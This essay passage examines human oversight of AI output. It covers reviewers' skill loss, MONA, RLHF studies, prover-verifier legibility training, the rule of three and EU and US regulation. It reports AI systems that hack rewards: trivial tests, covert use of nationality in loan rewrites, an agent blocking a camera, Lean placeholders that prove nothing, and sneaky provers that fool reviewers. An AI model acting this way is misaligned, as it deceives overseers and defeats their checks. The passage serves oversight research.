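| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more curious among them may have learned more. But the last group let the AI write the code and did very well, so it seems possible to delegate the writing and still understand the result.

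The experiment measured how well people learned a new skill in about an hour, but Bainbridge also worried about people losing skills they already had. A 2025 study of Polish clinics by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues addresses that worry more closely. After the clinics introduced AI that spots growths during colonoscopies, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so differences between the patients may explain some of the drop.

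A profession can also lose a skill by training fewer people. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, reports that George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics that year. Park mainly blames budget cuts, but also the belief that machines can now do the work. Mathematicians are still needed even when a proof assistant such as Lean checks the proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. When one research team had an automated system translate the disproof into Lean, the system filled gaps with placeholders that Lean accepted but that proved nothing. Recognising such a placeholder takes someone who knows the mathematics.

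### When approval becomes a formality

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose a "cognitive integrity threshold", which is the least understanding a person needs in a particular job to oversee an AI system. They break it down into three abilities:

- Verification is the ability to find contradictions and unsupported steps in an output that sounds plausible.
- Reconstruction is the ability to rebuild the reasoning under time pressure, without a summary from the AI.
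- Boundary awareness is the ability to recognise that evidence is missing or the risk is too high, and to stop or call for help.

Below the threshold, people can still approve and reject outputs, which Lin and colleagues call "empty oversight". They distinguish it from automation bias. A sceptical, attentive reviewer may notice that something is wrong but be unable to work out what, while someone who defers too readily may still be able to take over in an emergency. Warning people not to trust AI too much could therefore reduce automation bias without restoring lost understanding.

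Lin and colleagues say that oversight often collapses at the threshold instead of declining steadily. This is plausible, but they have no measurements that locate the threshold. Understanding might decline gradually and only seem to collapse because nobody tests it until something goes wrong. Their practical advice applies either way. They recommend regular checks without AI help, such as asking a programmer to diagnose a planted bug. If people fail, the institution should redesign the work, narrow the person's role or transfer responsibility to someone who can exercise it.

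The threshold may be too strict for opaque outputs. Even when the choice of a molecule has no short rationale, chemists can oversee it to some extent by testing the molecule in stages. But Lin and colleagues hold that strength in one ability can't make up for the loss of another. If so, nobody could oversee this choice, because nobody could reconstruct the reasons for it.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest ways to slow the decline. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the AI's, regularly do the underlying work unaided, and rotate between tasks. Organisations could plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them, and watch for review times that stay constant as the work gets more complicated. Some of these measures work even when a reviewer's judgement has declined, because they don't depend on the reviewer noticing the decline. But monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace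 surveillance, and people may dislike tools that make them think harder.

The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to step in, but as the World Economic Forum article points out, this doesn't guarantee that they can tell when to intervene.

Empty approvals could also affect later AI systems, because developers often train models on users' reactions. Mitchell and colleagues worry that if tired reviewers approve output that sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will lead models to produce more of it, which will make the next reviewers less careful. They present this as a possible feedback loop and have not measured it.

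### Rewarding results or rewarding steps

Developers face a similar choice between reasons and outcomes when they train an AI system. Under outcome-based supervision, they reward it for the final result, such as a payment program that charges customers correctly. Under process-based supervision, they reward each step that a person endorses, such as finding the cause of double charges before changing any code.

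In 2022 Jonathan Uesato and colleagues compared rewarding language models for correct final answers with rewarding them for correct reasoning steps, using school mathematics problems. The two methods led to similar numbers of correct answers, but rewarding only the answers left more mistakes in the reasoning, which a reviewer who checked only the answers would have missed.

Outcome-based training is attractive because it can use any result that a computer can score. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, states as a law that AI is easier to train on a task the easier the task is to verify, and predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. By this Wei means tasks with five properties:

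- People agree on what a good solution is.
- Checking a solution takes seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at once.
- The score closely tracks quality.
- The score ranks solutions, so that the system can improve gradually.

This is a rule of thumb, but it fits well with the success of AI in games, programming and formal mathematics. It also gives a reason to expect opaque outputs where results are easy to score, because training there can go far beyond what people could have demonstrated.

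Catastrophic side effects have few of these properties. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram works. A layperson can check that photos upload, but not that the site keeps private messages private. Wei also says that someone can propose a new diet in a sentence but would need years to test it. If training rewards what is quick to measure, it will improve the stated task much more reliably than it removes slow or hidden harm.

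### Approving steps before seeing their results

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) describe a training method meant to prevent reward hacking by keeping an AI system to plans that people understand. In reward hacking, a system earns a high reward in a way its designers would object to. This is especially hard to detect when it takes several steps that each look harmless.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system learns to choose a first action that maximises

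r₁ + E[r₂ + r₃ + …],

where r₁ is the immediate reward and the rest is the expected total of later rewards. (Developers often give later rewards less weight.) MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", replaces the later rewards with A₁, an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

r₁ + A₁.

The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action leads to. The system can still learn long plans, but it gets no extra reward for an early step whose purpose the overseer doesn't understand.

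Farquhar and colleagues compared the methods in three artificial settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned a reward for correct tests, regardless of how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests and programs that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, thorough tests.

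In the second setting, a model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on it from the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues invented the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training rarely triggered the monitor but still scored almost perfectly. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to base its decision on the tone. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

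The third setting was a simple simulated grid in which an agent earned a reward for each of two blocks it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the session when it detected a block going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to obstruct the camera's view and push in both blocks, while with MONA it pushed in only one.

In the two language-model settings, both methods used the same feedback, so MONA prevented the hacking even though its overseer was no better at spotting it. But the hacking returned in the loan setting when Farquhar and colleagues based the approval on results. They had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and rewarded the rewritten application according to how that decision turned out. The trained model again learned to covertly include the nationality. Approval protected against hacking only when it depended on whether a step looked good beforehand.

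MONA can't prevent a hack that takes a single step, such as a program that hard-codes the answers to its tests. It also gives up some good strategies that people can't understand, and would probably never have found AlphaGo's move 37. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they prefer better monitoring.

### Training on approval

A system trained with MONA still has an incentive to make each step look good to its overseer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how such an incentive affects human reviewers in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), developers collect people's judgements of a model's outputs, train a second model to predict those judgements, and reward the first model for outputs the second rates highly.

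Wen and colleagues trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. They then asked people to judge outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Training made the models barely more accurate, but reviewers accepted far more of the wrong outputs:

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
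|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot users' general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The reward for programs imitated reviewers, who usually wrote only a few simple tests. After training, incorrect programs often passed every test the reviewers wrote. They were also harder to read, with more complicated structure and fewer separate functions, so reviewers relied even more on testing. A reviewer judged one such program correct although it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while a program written before training that passed 58.3% failed the reviewer's first test. Reviewers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't making less effort.

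*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, gives good reasons to doubt that ordinary training would have such large effects. In it, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model didn't see the story at all. The model being trained therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could only reward answers for sounding right.

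Chandna, Fluri and Carroll gave both models the full stories and used a newer language model. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, and that a limit on program length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. However, they re-ran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the study with human reviewers. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

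So the rates in the table are poor estimates of what happens when a reward model can distinguish truth from falsehood. They may be more relevant to opaque outputs, because a reviewer who can't follow an output's rationale, like a judge who hasn't read the story, is likely to reward whatever sounds convincing. The comparison is imperfect, since Wen and colleagues' model usually lacked the facts too, while an AI system that produces an opaque output may have much more information than its reviewer.

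### When it makes sense to trust results

Judging by results is often the best policy. Most people who use a calculator couldn't explain its circuits, and regulators approve some medicines whose mechanism nobody knows. A reviewer who insisted on an explanation in such cases would give up large benefits for little extra safety.

Results can also show that persuasive reasons are mistaken. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats. They had good reason to, because irregular heartbeats made sudden death more likely and the drugs reduced them. A large randomised trial then found that patients who took encainide or flecainide, two of these drugs, were more than twice as likely to die as those who took a placebo. Reviewing the reasons more carefully might never have revealed this.

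In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek consider computer simulations too complex for anyone to retrace. They argue that scientists can be justified in believing a simulation's result if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program, comparing its results with the world, testing whether the results hold under small changes, looking at the history of similar methods, and consulting experts.

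This is a good answer to the view that people should never trust what they can't follow. But some of the evidence comes from understanding the method, even if nobody can follow each calculation, so the argument gives less support to a reviewer who has only a record of past results. Being right most of the time is also too low a standard when a single failure could be catastrophic.

### What a record without disasters can rule out

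Statisticians have a simple way to calculate how much reassurance a clean record provides. As with the comprehension audits, the chance that n independent uses all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the probability that a use causes a disaster. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

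This is called the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 1,000 uses without a disaster, the 95% upper bound on the disaster rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, there would be 30 disasters on average in the next 10,000 uses.

| Uses without a disaster | Upper bound on the disaster rate | Expected disasters in the next 10,000 uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
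| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.03 |

A best guess would be lower than the upper bound. Someone who began by considering every possible rate equally likely would expect about 10 disasters in the next 10,000 uses after a clean record of 1,000. The true rate could also be zero. Reasons can help tell these possibilities apart. If the shop's payment system runs under an account that can't delete records, the shop has good grounds, even before the first use, to think the system will almost never delete them. The shop would need three million uses without a deletion to get an upper bound of one in a million from the record alone.

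The rule assumes that the uses are independent. If the payment system erases the shop's records every 31 December, a thousand payments in one week in March provide no evidence about that fault, because none of them could reveal it. Adding a thousand more shops in the same week wouldn't help.

The rule also depends on conditions staying the same. A clean record with small payments may be weak evidence about large ones, and an update to the AI system may make its old record irrelevant. Success can change conditions too, because people give a system harder tasks and more permissions once they trust it.

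When harm is delayed, only the older part of a system's record is evidence of its safety. Suppose people use a system 100 times a week for ten weeks, and a disaster takes six weeks to become visible. Only the 400 uses from the first four weeks are old enough for a disaster to have shown. The upper bound on the disaster rate is therefore about 0.75%, more than twice the figure for 1,000 uses.

Even a low upper bound on the chance of disaster is hard to accept when the harm is irreversible, because preventing the next disaster doesn't undo the first. If a disaster would kill a million people, a 0.3% chance of one means 3,000 expected deaths per use.

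False measurements can make the record worthless. If monitoring detects each disaster independently with probability d, the upper bound on the disaster rate rises to about 3/(nd). After 1,000 apparently clean uses, monitoring that detects 10% of disasters leaves an upper bound of 3%. If a system learns to hide its failures, as the agent did by blocking the camera, d may be zero, and then a clean record of any length gives no upper bound.

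## What it costs to require understandable outputs

An organisation that distrusts clean records could approve only outputs its reviewers understand, but it may then have to reject better ones. Suppose a shop asks an AI system to plan its delivery routes. The shortest plan covers 1,000 kilometres a day, with vans crossing each other's paths for no reason the dispatcher can see. In the shortest plan the dispatcher understands, each van serves one district and the total is 1,080 kilometres, so requiring an understandable plan adds 80 kilometres of driving a day.

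If V(x) is the value of an output x, the cost of requiring understanding is

(highest V(x) among all available outputs) − (highest V(x) among outputs the reviewer can understand).

Requiring understandable outputs does not reduce quality if at least one of the best outputs is understandable, for example if some district plan also covers only 1,000 kilometres. Any loss in quality also depends on the reviewer, and may shrink if the dispatcher learns more about route planning.

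V(x) is the output's true value, including any harm it does, and may be unknown in advance. If the shop dropped the requirement, it would choose the plan that looked best, which might rely on a street that a school closes every afternoon. The formula therefore gives the most that the shop could gain by dropping the requirement, but the shop could also end up worse off.

An AI system that has to give understandable answers may get more of them wrong. A reviewer may reject a good design because nobody can explain it. Review also takes time, which delays good outputs and keeps staff from other work.

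### Training a system to be checkable

Of these costs, researchers have measured lost accuracy most directly. It depends on legibility, which is how easily a weaker checker can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school maths problems, rewarding it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once. Late in training, its solutions were largely unintelligible even when the answers were right.

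They then tried to train for legibility, using a large model called the prover and a verifier that had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. They wanted the pair to have two properties:

- **Completeness:** the prover's solutions are always correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover of the same kind could write.

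Let c(x, z) be 1 if z is a correct solution to problem x and 0 if not, and let v(x, z) be 1 if the verifier accepts it. Completeness means that c(x, π(x)) = v(x, π(x)) = 1 for every problem x, where π is the prover. Soundness means that, for every x and every prover π′ of the same kind,

c(x, π′(x)) = 0 ⇒ v(x, π′(x)) = 0.

A verifier that rejected everything would be sound but useless, so the pair needs both properties. Language models can only approximate them. Training proceeds in rounds:

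1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover receives an instruction to be either helpful or sneaky. In the helpful role it earns a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect solutions that convince it.
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training material, and the next round starts with fresh copies of both models.

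The sneaky solutions became more subtle. An early one answered a question about selling lemonade by rambling about the meaning of the word "lemonade". A later one worked out how much paint two flatmates needed and made a single mistake, giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates bought four gallons instead of three.

The verifier became harder to fool over the rounds, but only if it was a suitable size. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because a prover can easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself.

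### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues then asked 75 people to judge solutions, allowing 45 seconds for each, and collected 15,983 judgements. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correctness as on those from less heavily trained models. With the helpful prover, people became faster and more accurate over the rounds, and by the end they judged its solutions about as well as the starting model's. Training the prover to write for a small model also helped people, which Kirchner and colleagues had not expected.

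The legible model solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss called the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports accuracy of about 60% for the legible model and 80% for the other.

A simple calculation shows when legibility is worth the loss in performance. Suppose each model attempts 100 problems, and reviewers misjudge a share e of the legible model's solutions and 2e of the other model's, with the same error rates for right and wrong solutions.

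| Reviewers' error rate (legible / other) | Correct solutions approved (legible / other) | Incorrect solutions approved (legible / other) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% / 20% | 54 / 64 | 4 / 4 |
| 20% / 40% | 48 / 48 | 8 / 8 |
| 30% / 60% | 42 / 32 | 12 / 12 |

In this example, the legible model makes twice as many mistakes and reviewers miss them half as often, so legibility doesn't reduce false acceptances. It helps only if reviewers judge the other model's solutions so poorly that they reject many good ones. The case for legibility is stronger if the system may be trying to deceive its reviewers, since the verifier was trained against deliberate deception. But the evidence that people find the sneaky solutions harder to judge in later rounds comes from a pilot with ten participants. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected their judgments.

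The participants could have solved these problems themselves with enough time, so the experiment measured legibility to people in a hurry. People who lack the necessary knowledge may benefit less. Training also requires known answers, which are scarce for the outputs that most exceed reviewers' comprehension. Kirchner and colleagues mention another limit, that some judgements are hard to put into words, such as why a face belongs to a particular person.

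### Translating a solution afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suspected that they had overestimated the legibility tax because their model had to find the answer and justify it in the same text. Kim and Lee separate these jobs. They train a solver only to get answers right and then leave it unchanged. A translator rewrites the solver's solution for a small verifier, keeping the final answer. A second, "sneaky" translator knows the right answer but argues for a wrong one. If training worked perfectly, the verifier would accept a translation exactly when the solver was right.

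| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver's answers after translation | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older method | 22.3% |

Translation lost about one correct answer per thousand problems. The older method may be better than its low score suggests, because Kim and Lee's version wrote its proof without reasoning first, which they acknowledge could also explain the score. Their models were small and already old, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. They observed that the translations became shorter and more structured, but did not test them with people. So translation can preserve accuracy, but nobody has shown that it helps a human reviewer catch mistakes.

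Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, even if it doesn't give the solver's own reasons. This hardly matters for a maths problem, because a valid argument supports the answer regardless of who thought of it. It matters more for a program, because the user runs the program itself, which may do things the argument doesn't cover. A translator might write a clear and correct argument that the shop's payment patch stops double charges, but leave out that the patch also erases the shop's records once a year.

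### Whether weaker models can follow stronger ones

If legibility and ability conflict in general, the most capable models should be the hardest for weaker ones to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, using 84,396 pieces of written reasoning by 12 openly available models, covering maths, science and logic. They gave two small models increasingly long opening sections of a stronger model's reasoning and measured how often the small models could finish the problem correctly.

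The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 81% of the problems right but came 11th out of 12 in how much its reasoning helped the small models. The overall correlation between accuracy and usefulness to weaker models was −0.39. This is weak evidence of a general conflict between the two, because Kimi K2 Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and was the most useful, while the least useful model was seventh in accuracy. Ranking the twelve models by their overall scores gives a correlation of only about −0.17, which could easily be chance.

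Roytburg and colleagues also had small models check finished solutions. In maths, they raised fewer false alarms when the reasoning came from models that had been more useful to them. In graduate-level science, this link disappeared after adjusting for length, probably because the small models didn't know the relevant facts. Like the medieval reader of the air-conditioner drawing, a reader who lacks the relevant knowledge can't judge the steps even when all of them are set out.

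The study tested no people, so it can't show that making reasoning more useful to weaker models would make it easier for people to check. But it does suggest that legibility suffers partly because reward models, which developers use to score outputs during training, barely rewarded usefulness to weaker models. Some of the legibility tax may exist only because developers haven't tried to reduce it.

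### How large the cost has to be

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that accuracy and interpretability generally conflict. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports that a few rules based on age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Rudin argues that when many models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple. People who understand a model can also find mistakes in it and in its data, so interpretability may improve accuracy.

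*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about a superintelligent AI with limited powers of government. Rost distinguishes opacity, which better tools might remove, from incomprehensibility, where people could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it. COMPAS is only opaque, because its developer treats a fairly simple statistical model as a trade secret. But if an AI governs better than people precisely because it thinks in ways they can't, it loses that advantage when it must reason in ways they can follow. Yudkowsky similarly claims that a plan people fully understand must come from a weak AI.

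Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of task. Whether someone is rearrested depends heavily on luck and on events that no questionnaire records. Even the best possible predictor would often be wrong, so a simple rule can do almost as well. Go involves no chance, and a program can keep improving long after people stop understanding why its moves are good. Rudin's evidence is therefore most relevant to predictions from noisy data, and much less so to designs, proofs and long plans.

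Rost's argument applies only if the AI's advantage comes from reasoning that people can't follow. An AI could also be better because it is faster, knows more or tries more possibilities, and people might understand its output once they had it. For example, two people simplified and improved the AI-written 3SUM proof. An AI can also find an answer through incomprehensible reasoning and then justify it with an understandable argument.

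### Costs in games and design

Games give some idea of how much requiring understandable outputs would reduce performance. Shin Jinseo narrowly beat the Go program KataGo with a two-stone head start, which suggests that the gap between the best human and the best program is very roughly two stones. If KataGo could play only moves that Shin understood, it would probably become weaker by less than that, because people can understand many moves they would not have found.

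In simple games, an understandable strategy can perform as well as an opaque one. In 2018 Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama copied a neural network's strategy for the video game Pong into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and the tree played just as well. It had hundreds of branches, though, so tracing one decision was much easier than grasping the whole strategy. Abhinav Verma and colleagues produced a short, readable program that drove a simulated racing car. It was slower than a neural network on the track used for training but coped better with unfamiliar tracks, so a test on the training track alone would have shown only its disadvantage.

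An understandable output can also be more valuable when someone else has to continue the work. In 2024, Karim Hamade and colleagues had strong chess programs share control of one side with a weaker program that imitates human players. Programs trained to suit this partner did better in these games than a conventional program that was stronger at ordinary chess.

Some apparent losses in performance are illusory. If a system earns part of its score by cheating, as the agent that blocked the camera did, a requirement that stops the cheating will lower the score but improve the output.

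NASA used a computer to evolve antennas for three small satellites it launched in 2006. The antennas looked like bent paper clips. Two of them together had an efficiency of 93%, compared with 38% for two conventional antennas from a contractor. A rule against shapes that engineers couldn't explain would have excluded the better design. But the difference probably overstates how much efficiency such a rule would sacrifice, because the contractor's antenna was not necessarily the best that engineers could have understood. NASA could accept the strange shape fairly safely because it could measure the antenna before launch.

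### Review as a limit on speed

Even if the best output is perfectly understandable, someone has to spend time understanding it. Suppose a programmer takes eight hours to write a change and a colleague takes one hour to review it. If an AI system writes the change in six minutes, the total falls from 9 hours to 1.1, so the work goes about eight times as fast. An AI system that wrote it instantly would make the work only nine times as fast. If writing takes w hours, review takes r hours and AI makes the writing k times as fast, the overall speedup is

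(w + r) / (w/k + r),

which can never exceed (w + r)/r, however large k becomes.

Hiring more reviewers can speed up review when the changes are independent, but not when each step depends on the last, as in a series of experiments where each result determines the next test. Ten such steps with an hour's review each will take at least ten hours. Sampling, as in comprehension audits, takes fewer hours but leaves most outputs without this kind of scrutiny.

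Faster review can make up for some of the quality lost by requiring legibility. People judged the helpful prover's solutions faster as its training went on. If a legible design takes one hour to review and a slightly better one takes forty, the legible one may be worth more because people can use it sooner.

### What the law requires people to understand

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to properly understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, watch for automation bias, override the output and stop the system. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and the oversight measures must match the system's risks and autonomy.

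This does not require overseers to understand why the system produced each output. A bank employee could correctly interpret a score as an 8% chance that an applicant will default, and know that the scoring system is unreliable for self-employed people, without knowing why this applicant scored 8%. *Translational model for Human Oversight measures* (2021) quotes the original proposal, which expected overseers to "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations. The final law expects them to "properly understand the relevant" capacities and limitations. This weaker wording is more realistic, because even the developers of a large AI model don't fully understand it.

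The law is stricter about some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. The reviewers still don't have to understand how the system found the match, because they can compare the faces themselves.

None of these rules for high-risk systems applies yet. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late, and by October only one had appeared, on quality management. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes a draft standard that will cover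 human oversight. The paper argues that agents need a level of oversight that varies from one action to the next, and that no existing system for enforcing rules while an agent runs can provide this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly argues that Article 14 assumes a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents.

American bank regulators have gone further in excluding such systems. In April 2026 they replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Those categories include many of the systems most likely to produce outputs that bank staff can't follow. The regulators tell banks to use their existing risk management to decide on controls for anything the guidance doesn't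 cover.

For other models, the guidance recommends "effective challenge", meaning criticism by independent experts with enough standing to get things changed. It acknowledges that evaluating a model's theory may be less practical in some cases than comparing the model with others or using interpretability measures. A bank with an urgent need may use a model before anyone has validated it if the bank takes extra care, such as by limiting the model's use. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from another of the regulators, states that banks will face no criticism merely for departing from the guidance. It also announces plans to ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems.

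### Competition

The Federal Reserve's guidance lists competition among the reasons banks have adopted new kinds of model. Competition can also lead a company to drop a requirement worth keeping. Suppose understanding every output costs a company $2 million a year and prevents an average of $10 million in harm, of which the company would pay for only $1 million. Dropping the requirement saves the company a net $1 million and costs everyone else $9 million. A company that kept the requirement would have to charge more than its rivals or accept lower profits.

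A law that applied to all the competitors would remove this disadvantage, and making companies pay for more of the harm would reduce the temptation. But governments also compete, and a country that requires understandable outputs will find it harder to keep the requirement if companies elsewhere can sell similar products without it. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) notes that the EU presented its amendments to the AI Act as simplification and as protection for Europe's competitiveness. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments only bought time.

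### Requiring understanding only when the stakes are high

Requiring understanding only for outputs that could do serious harm would reduce the time reviewers need. Article 14 and the bank guidance both match the effort to the risk. If a company produces 1,000 outputs a week and each takes four hours to review and understand, limiting the requirement to the riskiest 50 cuts that work from 4,000 hours a week to 200.

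But the company may need to understand the outputs to tell which are risky. If 20 of the 1,000 are dangerous and the sorting process catches 80% of those, four will skip the careful review. Sorting by what an output can affect is safer than sorting by what it appears to do, because the company can see that a program has permission to delete records even if nobody can follow its code.

Harm can also come from many outputs that each seem minor. A programmer or an AI agent could split a risky change into ten small ones that all fall below the threshold. The Federal Reserve's guidance recommends assessing models together as well as separately, because several may depend on each other or on the same mistaken assumption. The same precaution makes sense for code and plans.

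Limiting the requirement reduces the total cost, but not the cost for each important output. That may be very high, since people are most likely to want help beyond their own understanding with their hardest and most important problems. Suppose an opaque design for a power grid's emergency controls is worth $5 million more than the best understandable one, leaving disasters aside, and a disaster would cost $10 billion. Requiring understanding is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of disaster by more than

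$5 million / $10 billion = 0.05%.

The operator may be unable to measure such a small difference. By the rule of three, just putting an upper bound of 0.05% on the opaque design's disaster rate would take about 6,000 independent uses without a disaster, and a power grid may need its emergency controls only a few times in a decade.
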